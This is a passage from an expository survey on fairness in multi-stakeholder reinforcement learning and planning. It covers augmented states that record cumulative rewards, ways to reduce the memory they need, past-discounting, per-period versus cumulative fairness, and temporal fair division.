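|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash (geometric mean) | 2 | 7.56 | 5.34 | 5.14 | 6.41 |
| | 3 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 3.25 | 3.46 |
| | 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 0.58 | 1.12 |
| | 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 2 | 3.00 | 0.39 | 3.48 | 4.07 |
| | 3 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 2.03 | 1.66 |
| | 4 | 1.70 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
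| | 5 | 1.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An equally weighted sum scored zero on both measures in every case. For Nash welfare, reward-aware value iteration was clearly the best method, and with five groups it scored almost twice as high as Welfare Q-learning.

The results for the minimum are less convincing. With two groups, both turn-taking methods beat a planner that should be close to optimal, but another result in the paper shows that the planner missed a better policy. When Peng and colleagues ran it with the power mean for $p = -10$, which is close to the minimum, it scored 5.279. Totals of 5 and 6 give that score, and no pair with a minimum below 4.9 can reach it. So the taxi could have achieved a minimum of about 5, but the planner found only 3 when maximising the minimum directly. Similarly, with three groups, the planner scored 5.00 for Nash welfare but only 3.31 for the power mean with $p =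 0.001$, although the two measures are almost identical.

The test environments were also deterministic, so the experiments measure how well each method searches for a fixed schedule. They don't show how much a record of past rewards helps when random events disrupt that schedule.

Peng and colleagues also describe a version for unknown environments. In each state, the agent takes the action it has tried least until it has good estimates of that state's transition probabilities. It then runs the planner on the states it knows, and goes back to exploring if the resulting policy isn't good enough. They prove a similar guarantee for this version but do not test it.

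### Planning with whole distributions

The method of Ávila Pires and colleagues stores the probability distribution of the future return vector for each augmented state, rather than a single number. In each round, it computes the distribution that every action would produce, and for each state and stock it keeps the action with the highest expected value of $W(\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{X})$.

If every run ends within $T$ steps, the policy is optimal after $T$ rounds. With an infinite horizon and discounting, its welfare after $k$ rounds is below the optimum by at most a constant times $L\gamma^k$. Here $L$ is a number such that changing the returns by a total of $\delta$ changes the welfare $W$ by at most $L\delta$.

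The minimum satisfies this condition with $L = 1$. The geometric mean does not satisfy it for any $L$, which matters for the telescoping reward. If the stock is $(z_1, 0)$, giving one unit to the second stakeholder raises the geometric mean by at least $\sqrt{z_1}$. The stock grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ at every step, so these rewards have no upper limit, and the usual proofs for discounted problems need one. Ávila Pires and colleagues leave open whether the condition is necessary. For Nash welfare, a planner can avoid the problem by cutting off the run after $T$ steps. With two stakeholders, the resulting loss shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^{T/2}$, so the planner may have to look about twice as far ahead as it would for the minimum.

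A discontinuous objective can lead an agent to put off a reward forever. Suppose the agent can collect a reward of 1 now or wait, and its objective is 1 if the discounted return is above zero and 0 otherwise. Waiting one more step always looks as good as collecting now, since collecting later still gives a positive return. If the agent breaks ties in favour of waiting, it never collects the reward and its objective is 0.

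Ávila Pires and colleagues show that a telescoping reward reduces expected-welfare problems to ordinary ones, so a planner does not need whole return distributions to solve them. But once a planner knows the distribution of returns under a policy, it can score that policy under the minimum, Nash welfare or any other function without further learning. With a finite horizon, the distributional method can also handle some objectives that are not expected values, such as requiring that the return never be negative.

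To test the idea in a larger setting, they trained a neural network to play the video game Pong. One trained agent could aim for a range of final scores, depending on the stock it started with. This shows that a network can learn to act on accumulated rewards, but the task did not involve balancing the interests of stakeholders.

### Learning from recorded runs

Sometimes trial runs are too risky or expensive, and the decision-maker has only records of past decisions. Kim and colleagues propose a three-stage algorithm, AETDICE, for this situation.

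First, it adds the step number and accumulated rewards to every state in each recorded run and replaces each reward vector with the telescoping rewards.

Second, it looks for the occupancy measure in the augmented process that maximises $G$, minus a penalty for departing from the frequencies in the data. The solution assigns every recorded action a weight,

$$w = \max\left(0,\; 1 + \frac{e}{\beta}\right),$$

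where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The number $e$ is the action's telescoping reward plus the estimated value of the next augmented state, minus the estimated value of the current one. Actions that turn out better than expected get a weight above 1, and sufficiently bad ones get zero. If $G$ is concave, the telescoping rewards for the different scores must first be combined into one number. The algorithm learns the weights for this, which play the same role as the supporting weights behind an ex ante optimum.

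Third, it trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to $w$.

In the taxi simulation with two groups of passengers, the policy trained for ex post welfare scored 1.20 on that objective, and the policy trained for ex ante welfare scored 0.11. On ex ante welfare, the ex post policy scored 1.13 and the ex ante policy scored 1.80. All four scores are on a logarithmic scale. Kim and colleagues also compared the two policies halfway through a run, after the taxi had served the first group three times. The ex post policy switched to the second group, while the ex ante policy kept serving the first.

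When ex post welfare is the only goal, a simpler method does about as well as AETDICE. Kim and colleagues ran implicit Q-learning, an existing algorithm for recorded data, on the augmented states with the telescoping reward. It scored 6.56 to AETDICE's 6.67 in a maze with two goals, and 7.20 to 6.79 with three goals. Most of the benefit in these tasks therefore seems to come from the augmented state and the telescoping reward. The added complexity of AETDICE matters when $G$ is concave, because implicit Q-learning cannot optimise a function of several averages. On the simulated robot that should specialise within runs and balance its directions across them, AETDICE scored 13.69 and implicit Q-learning scored 12.23.

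Adding accumulated rewards to the state makes it harder to learn from recorded data, because the data must cover the relevant combinations of state, totals and step. A policy that stays close to the data cannot learn what to do at totals missing from it. Kim and colleagues measured this on a 5-by-5 grid with three objectives and runs of five steps. Thirty random runs covered only 32% of the augmented states that an agent could reach, and a policy trained on them achieved 68% of the possible improvement over random behaviour.

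They could improve on this without collecting new data. The environment's transitions don't depend on the totals, so a step recorded at totals of (2, 0) also shows what would have happened at (1, 1), once the algorithm recalculates the telescoping reward. Copying each recorded step to all the totals possible at that time raised coverage to 74% and the share of the possible improvement achieved to 80%. Copying cannot help with environment states that the recorded runs never visited.

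## How large the memory grows and how to shrink it

Suppose every reward is a whole number from 0 to $M$ and nothing is discounted. After $T$ steps, each stakeholder's total is one of $MT+1$ whole numbers, so with $n$ stakeholders there are up to

$$|S|\,(MT+1)^n$$

augmented states at that step. With 1,000 environment states, 100 steps and rewards of 0 or 1, this comes to about $10^9$ for three stakeholders and $10^{13}$ for five. A table with one eight-byte number for each augmented state would take up about 8 gigabytes in the first case and 84 terabytes in the second.

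Each additional stakeholder multiplies the number of entries by 101, whereas doubling the number of environment states only doubles it. The entries for one step can all be computed at the same time, and Peng and colleagues found that their planner ran about 560 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary processor. That speedup is enough to offset the extra computation from adding one stakeholder, but not two.

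### Totals that cannot occur or do not matter

The formula counts many combinations that never occur. If the assistant hands out exactly one unit per step, the totals after $t$ steps add up to $t$, so only $\binom{t+n-1}{n-1}$ combinations are possible. If it may also hand out nothing, there are $\binom{t+n}{n}$.

The welfare function can also reduce what the planner needs to store. Under egalitarian welfare, an amount that every stakeholder has received doesn't change how the planner's options compare, so the planner can subtract the lowest total from everyone's and store only how far each stakeholder is ahead of the worst-off one. The table shows the number of augmented states after 100 steps, again with 1,000 environment states.

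| What the planner stores | 3 stakeholders | 5 stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of totals | $1.0 \times 10^9$ | $1.1 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Totals, at most one unit per step | $1.8 \times 10^8$ | $9.7 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Totals, exactly one unit per step | $5.2 \times 10^6$ | $4.6 \times 10^9$ |
| Leads over the lowest total | $3.0 \times 10^7$ | $5.1 \times 10^{11}$ |

Egalitarian welfare allows one more reduction. With $k$ steps left, nobody can make up a lead of more than $Mk$, so the planner can record any larger lead as $Mk$. None of these reductions lowers the welfare the planner can achieve.

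Under Nash welfare, a policy that stores only the leads can choose the wrong action, because the best action also depends on the totals. Suppose Sam leads by 2 and the last action adds either (2, 0) or (0, 3). From totals of (1, 3), the products of the new totals are 9 and 6, so (2, 0) is better. From (11, 13), they are 169 and 176, so (0, 3) is better.

Large rewards cause a further difficulty. Suppose the assistant has a list of presents with different values and must give each one to Ruth or Sam. It can equalise their totals only if the list splits into two parts of equal value. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the list and the number of digits in the values. A table of totals solves it, but the method is called pseudopolynomial because the table grows with the values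 themselves. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves a similar result for deciding whether some policy gives a single stakeholder a certain expected return with at most a certain variance. With whole-number rewards, this problem has a pseudopolynomial algorithm, but no polynomial one unless P = NP.

### Rounding the totals

When rewards are fractions, or become fractions after discounting, Peng and colleagues' grid of width $\alpha$ keeps the table finite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the grid has about $(T/\alpha)^n$ points, so with three stakeholders, a grid ten times as coarse has a thousandth as many points. However, rounding to the grid introduces an error of up to $nT\alpha$ in the recorded totals.

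How much this error matters depends on the slope of $W$. Suppose Sam has 100 units. Rounding Ruth's total from 50.5 down to 50 lowers the geometric mean by 0.35, while rounding it from 0.5 down to 0 lowers it by 7.07. The slope grows without bound as Ruth's total approaches zero, which is why the guarantee for Nash welfare requires such a fine grid.

Peng and colleagues give $\sum_i \ln(R_i + 1)$ as an example of a smoother function. Its slope in each return is at most 1, so the error in welfare never exceeds the total error in the returns. With two stakeholders, 100 steps and an allowed error of 0.1, a grid width of 0.0005 is enough, compared with 0.0000005 for the geometric mean. But the function gives less protection to a stakeholder whose return is zero. It ranks (0, 100) above (9, 9), because $1 \times 101$ is more than $10 \times 10$.

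A width of 0.0005 still leaves 200,001 possible values per stakeholder. Without discounting, whole-number totals take only 101 values, so the planner should store them exactly.

A grid that is too coarse can make the record useless. If every reward is 1 and the grid width is 2, each step raises the total from 0 to 1 and then rounds it back down to 0. Peng and colleagues found that performance fell as they made the grid coarser. One remedy is to round up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the expected total correct, but this makes the record noisy.

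Discounting causes the same problem late in a run. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a grid width of 0.01, a reward of 1 is discounted to less than the grid width from step 459 onwards, so the record stops changing.

### Cutting off the horizon

With an infinite horizon, a planner that works backwards has to choose a last step. If rewards are at most 1, everything a stakeholder receives from step $T$ onwards is worth at most

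$$\sum_{t=T}^{\infty} \gamma^t = \frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, this falls below 0.01 after about 917 steps, when $0.99^T$ drops below 0.0001. Stopping there lowers the minimum of the returns by at most 0.01.

The geometric mean is again more sensitive. If one stakeholder has a return close to 100 and the other has received nothing before the cut-off, ignoring a return of 0.01 after it can lower the geometric mean by about $\sqrt{0.01 \times 100} = 1$. Keeping the loss below 0.01 in every case takes about 1,833 steps. Peng and colleagues remark informally that the first $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps (100 here) dominate the return. But those steps carry only 63% of the total weight, so a planner that stops there can miss a large part of the return.

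A cut-off also leaves out anyone whose benefits start after it. If each step is a day, 917 steps are about two and a half years, so someone whom a project first helps in its fourth year has a recorded return of zero. The plan's Nash welfare is then zero, however much everyone else receives.

The cut-off limits the number of steps but does not reduce the number of totals at each step, so the planner usually has to round the totals as well. The stock method from the previous section needs neither the cut-off nor the clock, but it divides past rewards by $\gamma$ at every step, so the stock can reach about a million by step 917. Under egalitarian welfare, the planner can record any lead above 100 as 100, because no future return can exceed 100.

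### Tracking only some stakeholders

A welfare objective sometimes combines a concave function of some returns with a plain sum of others. For example, a health service might maximise $\log R_1 + \log R_2 + R_3$, where the first two returns belong to groups of patients and the third to the staff. A past reward to the staff adds the same amount to every option, so the planner can leave $R_3$ out of the record. Kim and colleagues point out that, in general, the augmented state needs only the returns that enter the objective nonlinearly.

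One experiment in a 5-by-5 grid world started with three objectives inside logarithms and added 97 that entered the welfare function only as a sum. With 30 random runs, the policy achieved 69% of the possible improvement over random behaviour, compared with 68% before the 97 were added, and the data covered the same share of the reachable augmented states. With rewards of 0 or 1 over 100 steps, tracking all 100 totals would allow up to $101^{100}$ combinations, compared with $101^3$ for tracking only the three inside logarithms.

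This works only if the linear returns are added as separate terms. The product $R_1 R_2$ is linear in each return when the other is fixed, but the policy must still remember both past totals. Leaving a person out of the record also reduces fairness, because a unit for that person then counts the same whether they have plenty or nothing. A planner should therefore not treat a stakeholder's return as linear just to save memory.

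A neural network can take the totals as inputs instead of looking them up in a table. Each additional stakeholder adds one input, but the network still has to learn from examples that cover the relevant totals. In the grid world, 30 runs covered 32% of the reachable augmented states with three nonlinear objectives, 26% with four and 24% with five. The policies did not get worse over this small range.

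Kim and colleagues also trained a simulated robot with 100 nonlinear objectives. Their method scored 28% higher than simple imitation of the data on the sum of the expected scores, and about 17% higher on the sum of the logarithms. The experiment shows that a network can handle 100 totals as inputs. It is weaker evidence about 100 stakeholders with separate interests, because the researchers derived all the objectives from the same two movement rewards.

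### Finite and learned memories

In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) define a memory as a finite set of states, a starting state and a rule for updating the state after each step, so a memory need not consist of totals. They prove that such a memory can track how well each stakeholder is doing if and only if there are finitely many possible results and, for each result, a finite-state machine can recognise the histories that lead to it.

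Totals over an unlimited run fail the first condition. A counter that restarts satisfies both conditions, so a decision-maker who checks fairness every 12 steps can track the next check with a counter from 0 to 11. With a fixed horizon, the totals also take finitely many values, and the only problem is how many there are.

A good policy may need less memory than these conditions suggest, because it doesn't always have to know everyone's exact total. If five customers are always waiting at a doughnut shop that bakes one doughnut per step, the server can serve them in turn and remember only who comes next, which takes five memory states. If customers are sometimes absent, serving them in turn may not be possible, and the server needs to remember more than who comes next.

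Alamdari and colleagues used this shop to compare several memories. In each of 100 steps, each of the five customers was at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut given to an absent customer went to waste. The server's reward at each step was the sum of $\log(\text{doughnuts so far} + 1)$ over the customers, or zero if it wasted the doughnut. The learners used different memories:

- everyone's total;
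- everyone's lead over the lowest total;
- everyone's total, reset to zero whenever all the totals were equal;
- a recurrent neural network, which learns for itself what to retain from the past.

They also tested a new algorithm, FairQCM, which stores everyone's total and reuses each step to learn what would have happened at other totals. For example, if the server gives a doughnut to the first customer when the totals are (2, 1, 0, 1, 1), FairQCM also learns from what would have happened at (3, 2, 1, 2, 2). Kim and colleagues later reused recorded runs in the same way.

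Alamdari and colleagues prove that FairQCM converges to the best policy if it stores its values in a table, keeps trying every action in every augmented state, and reduces its learning rate suitably. It must also choose the imaginary totals before it observes the result of the action. If it created extra examples only after winning a lottery, for instance, it would overestimate the chance of winning.

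In the doughnut shop, FairQCM achieved the highest Nash welfare. The recurrent network did better than some of the other memories and learned more quickly not to waste doughnuts, perhaps because avoiding waste requires little knowledge of the distant past. FairQCM also did best in a smaller version with three customers, 12 steps and a table instead of a network. The smaller version has at most 3,640 combinations of totals and customers present, and the larger one has about 3 billion. The larger experiment lasted only 100,000 steps, so even with up to 32 imaginary cases per step, the network had to generalise to nearly all of the combinations.

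Another experiment simulated a bank that granted one loan per step to applicants from two groups. Applicants in one group initially had a 50% chance of repaying, and those in the other had a 90% chance. The bank's fairness score at each step was minus the difference between the numbers of loans granted to the two groups. The bank also incurred a large penalty if its profit margin ended below 10%. FairQCM needed to store only the difference, which has 81 possible values over 40 steps. FairQCM again had the best fairness score, and all the methods reached the profit target.

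FairQCM had the same memory as one of the other learners in each experiment, so its advantage did not come from storing different information. But it also learned from larger batches, with 2,048 examples each in the doughnut shop, compared with 64 for the other learners that stored totals or leads. The results therefore show that FairQCM needs fewer steps in the environment, but not that it needs less computation.

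### Letting the past fade

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a record that gradually forgets. If stakeholder $i$ receives $u_i^t$ at step $t$, the record becomes

$$Z_i^t = \gamma_p Z_i^{t-1} + u_i^t,$$

where $\gamma_p$ is a past-discount factor between 0 and 1. At $\gamma_p = 1$ the record is the ordinary total, and at $\gamma_p = 0$ it contains only the latest reward. If no reward exceeds $u_{\max}$, a geometric series gives

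$$Z_i^t \le \frac{u_{\max}}{1-\gamma_p}$$

at any horizon. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma_p = 0.99$, the record never exceeds 100, while an ordinary total can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps. A reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps.

On a grid of width $\Delta$, Kumar and Yeoh show that the fading record needs at most $u_{\max}/((1-\gamma_p)\Delta)$ cells per stakeholder, rounded up, while an ordinary total needs a number that grows in proportion to the horizon. This comparison leaves out the errors that build up when the planner rounds at every step. For the fading record, these errors can add up to $\Delta/(1-\gamma_p)$. To keep them below 1 in the example, the planner needs a width of 0.01 and 10,000 cells per stakeholder. An ordinary total with fractional rewards needs a width of 0.0001 and 100 million cells. Despite this reduction, the total number of cells still grows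 exponentially with the number of stakeholders.

Each person's average reward stays between 0 and $u_{\max}$, but storing averages alone does not stop the memory from growing, because updating them requires the step number. If the average is 0.5, a reward of 1 raises it to 0.75 after one earlier step, but only to 0.505 after 99. Kumar and Yeoh show that updating a fading average requires only a fading count of the steps, which also stays below $1/(1-\gamma_p)$. Each new reward therefore gets a weight of at least $1-\gamma_p$, however long the run lasts.

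They also consider records of the form $\mathbf{Z}^{t+1} = A\mathbf{Z}^t + \mathbf{u}^{t+1}$, where the matrix $A$ can mix the stakeholders' entries. A standard theorem from control theory implies that such a record stays bounded for every bounded sequence of rewards exactly when all the eigenvalues of $A$ have absolute value below 1. Ordinary totals don't meet this condition because their $A$ is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues all equal 1. However, the theorem also covers reward sequences that a fair policy would avoid. If the assistant alternates between cake and tart, the gap between Ruth and Sam never exceeds 2, so a record of the gap stays small without discounting past rewards.

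Kumar and Yeoh tested the fading record in a simulation with ten stakeholders and two indivisible goods per step. Most stakeholders valued a good at a random amount between 0 and 1, but two always valued it at 0.8 or more. The training reward weighted the value of the goods handed out at 0.1 and the change in welfare, calculated from the record, at 0.9. They trained each policy for a million steps, with runs of 100 to 10,000 steps, then measured inequality using the true totals.

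With ordinary totals, the learner did well in runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than a learner with no memory, which always favoured the two advantaged stakeholders. Learners with fading records produced fairly equal totals even in the longest runs. A factor of 0.9 was enough under Nash welfare, while egalitarian welfare needed 0.99, perhaps because the minimum changes only when the worst-off stakeholder benefits.

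These results show that ordinary totals can slow learning, but not that they make fair policies impossible. A million steps contain 10,000 runs of 100 steps but only 100 runs of 10,000 steps. Kumar and Yeoh note that some of the weaker learners were still improving when training ended. Even without training, a rule that gives the goods to the two people with the lowest totals would keep the totals close together at any horizon.

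Under Nash welfare, the ordinary record also made fairness count for less as the run went on. One more unit for someone with a total of $Z$ adds 0.1 to the reward for value and about $0.9/Z$ to the reward for fairness. These amounts are equal when $Z$ is 9, but when $Z$ is 900 the fairness part is a hundredth of the value part. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, the record never exceeds 10, so the fairness part stays above 0.09. The shrinking fairness part cannot explain the similar failure under egalitarian welfare, where both parts grow in proportion to the length of the run.

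Past-discounting changes the objective, whereas rounding and cutting off the horizon approximate the welfare of the original returns. Their error shrinks as the grid gets finer or the horizon longer. Suppose that 22 steps ago Ruth received 10 units, and nobody has received anything since. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, her record is now about 1. If Sam receives 1 unit, the assistant will treat the two as about equal, although their totals are 10 and 1. This problem could not have shown up in the simulation, because the same two stakeholders had the advantage throughout, so a policy that corrected recent imbalances also kept the totals balanced.

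The change is even greater when welfare depends on discounted returns. Those returns give early rewards the most weight, so the stock method makes past rewards count for more at each step relative to new ones, while a fading record makes them count for less. A decision-maker should therefore use a fading record only after deciding that old inequalities ought to matter less, not merely because the exact record is too large.

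## Fairness in every period or fairness over the whole run

A past-discount factor of zero erases the record after every step, so a decision-maker who uses it judges each period by itself. Write $\mathbf{u}_t$ for the rewards that the stakeholders receive in period $t$. Per-period fairness scores a run by

$$\sum_t W(\mathbf{u}_t),$$

and cumulative fairness scores it by

$$W\Big(\sum_t \mathbf{u}_t\Big).$$

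Researchers who study networks call these slot-fairness and horizon-fairness.

A planner can often maximize per-period fairness without remembering past rewards. Past scores add the same amount to every option, as they do under a weighted sum, so the planner can treat $W(\mathbf{r})$ as an ordinary reward. If today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options, the planner doesn't need to look ahead either. Cumulative fairness is the welfare of the total rewards, so maximizing it can require a record of past rewards.

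In the household, cake and tart score the same in any week, so an assistant that optimizes only per-period fairness has no reason to alternate between them. It can buy cake all year, which gives Ruth a total of 156 and Sam 52, whereas alternating would give them 104 each.

### Two days with a car

Suppose Ruth and Sam share a car and can divide each day's use by the hour. A full Saturday is worth 4 units to Ruth and 1 to Sam. A full Sunday is worth 1 to Ruth and 4 to Sam.

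If Ruth gets a share $x$ of Saturday, the product of that day's rewards is $4x(1-x)$, which is highest at $x = 1/2$. The same holds on Sunday. Maximising Nash welfare day by day therefore gives (2, 0.5) and then (0.5, 2), for totals of (2.5, 2.5). Maximising the Nash welfare of the totals gives Ruth all of Saturday and Sam all of Sunday, for totals of (4, 4). Both plans give equal totals, but splitting each day loses three eighths of the possible benefit. Yet the second plan scores zero on both days by the per-period standard, because one person gets nothing each day.

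This plan depends on which day it is but needs no record of past rewards. It would need one if a coin toss each morning decided whether the day was worth (4, 1) or (1, 4). The per-period rule would still split every day in half. To maximise the expected geometric mean of the two-day totals, the household would give the first day to whoever values it more and the second day to the other person.

### When a longer view helps

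Judging fairness over the whole run sometimes leads to no fairer outcome than judging it in every period. Lodi, Olivier and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare*, prove this for problems that repeat unchanged, where benefits are linear in the decision and any mixture of two feasible decisions is also feasible. The decision-maker can then average the decisions in a plan and repeat that average every round, which gives everybody the same total as the original plan. The best single-round decision, repeated, is therefore as fair as any plan that varies.

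This result does not apply to the car, because the car's value changes from day to day. It also does not apply to indivisible choices. Suppose the decision-maker hands out one unit per round, worth 2 to one person and 1 to the other. No single round gives them equal value, but their totals are equal after three rounds if the first person gets one unit and the second gets two. More generally, if a unit is worth the whole number $\tau_i$ to person $i$, and $L$ is the least common multiple of these values, the shortest run that can give everyone the same positive total has $\sum_i L/\tau_i$ rounds.

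Exact equality can take a long time. In another example from Lodi and colleagues, each of two people also gets some benefit when the other receives the unit (15/37 for one and 15/47 for the other). Their totals cannot be exactly equal until 1,109 rounds have passed, or about three years of daily decisions. Five rounds leave a gap of about 13%, and fifteen can bring the totals within 0.1% of each other.

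A planner who minimises the gap in the totals at every step can also miss the fairest plan. Suppose the choices give three people $(\varepsilon, 0, 0)$, $(1/2, 1, 0)$ or $(1/2, 0, 1)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Using the last two choices once each gives everybody 1. But using either one first opens a gap of 1, so the planner keeps picking $(\varepsilon, 0, 0)$, and two people never receive anything.

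### What a shorter time scale costs

Si Salem and colleagues (2022), in *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation*, argue that cumulative fairness sacrifices less total welfare than per-period fairness. In their example, the decision-maker chooses a number $x$ between 0 and $x_{\max}$. Two people receive $(1+x, 1-x)$ in odd periods and $(1+x, 1+x)$ in even periods. Cumulative Nash welfare selects the largest $x$, which also maximises the sum, so nothing is lost. Per-period Nash welfare selects $x = 1/2$ and loses a share

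$$\frac{x_{\max} - 0.5}{x_{\max} + 2}$$

of the largest possible sum, or one sixth if $x_{\max} = 1$.

This loss arises only because the decision-maker must use the same $x$ in every period. If $x$ can change, the fair choice in each period is 0 in odd periods and 1 in even ones. This maximizes the sum and gives average rewards of (1.5, 1.5), compared with (2, 1) under the fixed cumulative optimum. The car example is better evidence for the claim because the household can divide each day differently, and the daily splits still lose three eighths of the benefit.

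Si Salem and colleagues also simulated caches, which store copies of files close to the users who request them. Cumulative fairness lowered total utility by less than 4% compared with a purely utilitarian policy, but we can't infer from this figure how much per-period fairness would have lowered it.

There are many time scales between one period and the whole run. Return to the car with a coin toss every morning, and suppose that Ruth and Sam must each get half of the days in every block of $m$ days. The best rule gives each day to whoever values it more until that person has used up their half of the block. The two people's combined benefit is then as follows:

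| Length of block | Average combined benefit per day |
|---|---|
| 1 day, split in half | 2.50 |
| 2 days | 3.25 |
| 4 days | 3.44 |
| 100 days | 3.88 |
| No limit | approaches 4 |

Lengthening the block from one day to two gives half of the possible gain. After that, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so very long blocks add little.

The same choice arises in mobile networks. A base station can transmit more data if it always serves the phone with the best current signal, but a phone with a poor signal may then wait a long time. *On the Fundamental Limits of Multi-user Scheduling under Short-term Fairness Constraints* (2019) describes a scheduler that meets fairness requirements over windows of any length, and whose average utility becomes optimal as the window grows. In *Multiscale Fairness and Its Application to Resource Allocation in Wireless Networks*, Altman,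 Avrachenkov and Ramanath (2011) include the averaging time in the definition of fairness, because applications need different time scales. A large download can tolerate a ten-second wait that would disrupt a phone call.

For some costs, requiring fairness only over the whole run seems harmless. *Fair Resource Allocation in Virtualized O-RAN Platforms* (Aslan, Iosifidis and colleagues, 2024) spreads energy costs fairly across a mobile network's servers over the network's whole operation. If one server uses more energy than the others for a few seconds, a lighter load later can make up for it.

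### Equal totals, unequal waiting

Alamdari and colleagues compare two ways to deliver 80,000 vaccines to countries A and B over four months. In the cheaper plan, A receives 20,000 in each of the first two months and B receives 20,000 in each of the last two. In the other plan, each country receives 10,000 every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 in total, but under the cheaper plan, people in B wait two months for their first dose.

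To separate such plans, they define several standards that differ in when the decision-maker checks fairness:

- Long-term fairness checks only at the end of the run.
- Periodic fairness checks every $p$ steps.
- Anytime fairness checks after every step.
- Bounded fairness checks whenever some chosen condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses.

At each check under anytime fairness, the decision-maker looks at how well every stakeholder has done so far, not just at the latest rewards as in per-period fairness. The table adds a third plan, in which the countries take turns receiving 20,000. Each plan's score is the smaller of the two countries' amounts at each check, in thousands, added up over all the checks.

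| Plan | Each month alone | Totals, every month | Totals, every two months | Totals, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Take turns | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Equal shipments | 40 | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Taking turns is as good as equal shipments if fairness is checked every two months, although it scores zero by the per-period standard. It also needs half as many deliveries, so a decision-maker who accepts a one-month wait can save money. COVAX, the international vaccine programme during the Covid-19 pandemic, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account.

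When the scores from each check are added up, a planner still needs to remember only the totals and the step number. If the decision-maker instead judges a run by its worst check, the planner must also remember the lowest score so far, because a later check changes the result only if it scores below that.

### Hardship, late arrivals and early endings

Cumulative fairness is harder to defend when later rewards cannot make up for low earlier ones. Ambulance coverage, which Lodi and colleagues study, is a clear example. In their model, a zone is covered on a given day if enough ambulances can reach it in time, and they minimise the difference in how often the most and least covered zones are covered. But coverage on other days does not help someone who has a heart attack on a day when their zone is uncovered. The model also requires a minimum share of zones to be covered each day, which protects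 the city as a whole but not any particular zone.

A decision-maker can often deal with hardship by changing how rewards are measured. In the car example, suppose each person's daily reward is the square root of its earlier value, so that very low amounts hurt more. Allocating whole days then gives each person a total of 2, and splitting each day equally gives 2.12. The cumulative optimum gives 80% of each day to the person who values it more, for a total of 2.24 each, so equal daily shares are still not the best plan.

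If falling below some level would be disastrous, the decision-maker can set a floor in every period and maximise cumulative welfare subject to it. For example, guaranteeing both people at least a quarter of each day gives totals of (3.25, 3.25) in the original units, which keeps half of the gain from trading across time.

Kumar and Yeoh use two stories about Alice and Bob to show how each standard can go wrong. One shows that a small inequality that looks unavoidable at any single step can grow large if it always favours the same person. A cake and a doughnut arrive at every step. The cake is worth 0.2 to Alice and 0.3 to Bob, and the doughnut is worth 0.5 to either. A decision-maker who maximises the smaller of the two rewards at each step always gives Alice the doughnut and Bob the cake. After 100 steps, Alice has 50 and Bob has 30. Giving Bob both items on 20 of those steps would leave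 each of them with 40, for the same combined total.

In the other example, Alice is alone for ten steps and then Bob joins. If one unit arrives per step and the decision-maker equalises the totals, Bob gets everything for the next ten steps and Alice gets nothing. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that this could be unfair to Alice, who took nothing from Bob while he was absent. Giving older rewards less weight would shorten her wait. Another option is to start Bob's record at Alice's current total, so that only rewards after his arrival affect the comparison.

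Whether to require fairness in every period or over the whole run depends on why Bob was absent. A patient whom the hospital wrongly left off the waiting list has a stronger claim to catch up than a new employee who missed earlier perks, and a per-period rule would not account for that claim.

Cumulative plans also depend on the run continuing. If the car breaks down after Saturday, the plan that would have produced (4, 4) leaves Ruth with 4 and Sam with nothing. Suppose the chance of this is one half, and the household wants the highest expected geometric mean of the final totals. Giving each person a whole day scores 2, and splitting each day in half scores 1.75. The best plan scores about 2.24. It gives Ruth five sixths of Saturday and Sam the rest, then gives Sam all of Sunday if the car still works. A known risk of an early ending is therefore a reason to hedge, but not to judge each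 day in isolation.

If nobody can estimate the risk, the decision-maker may want a guarantee that the totals are fair whenever the run stops.

### Which guarantees can hold at every date

Researchers in temporal fair division study when such a guarantee is possible for indivisible items that arrive over time. The decision-maker must assign each item immediately and permanently. In most of this work, the decision-maker knows in advance what will arrive and how much everyone values it, so the solution is a fixed schedule of assignments that can be followed without remembering past ones.

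An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's bundle of items to their own. This is impossible with one desirable item and two people, so researchers usually settle for envy-freeness up to one item, or EF1. For desirable items, EF1 means that any envy can be eliminated by removing one item from the other person's bundle. Elkind, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, call an allocation TEF1 if it satisfies EF1 after every round.

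With two people, a TEF1 allocation always exists, as He and colleagues proved for desirable items in 2019 and Elkind and colleagues proved for chores. The method for chores gives each new chore to a person who doesn't envy the other. If each person comes to prefer what the other has received since the last envy-free date, the planner swaps those parts of their bundles. The planner makes these swaps while drawing up the timetable, so nobody has to hand anything over later.

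A planner must know future values to guarantee EF1 after every item. Suppose the first item is worth 2 to both people and goes to Ruth. The next item is worth 4 to Ruth and 1 to Sam, and it must go to Sam, who would otherwise have nothing while Ruth had two items. Now each prefers the other's item. If a third item worth 4 to Ruth and 2 to Sam arrives, giving it to either person violates EF1. A planner who knew these values in advance would have given the first item to Sam and the second to Ruth. Without that knowledge, the planner can be forced to violate EF1 whoever gets the first item, because Ruth's and Sam's values for the later items could be swapped.

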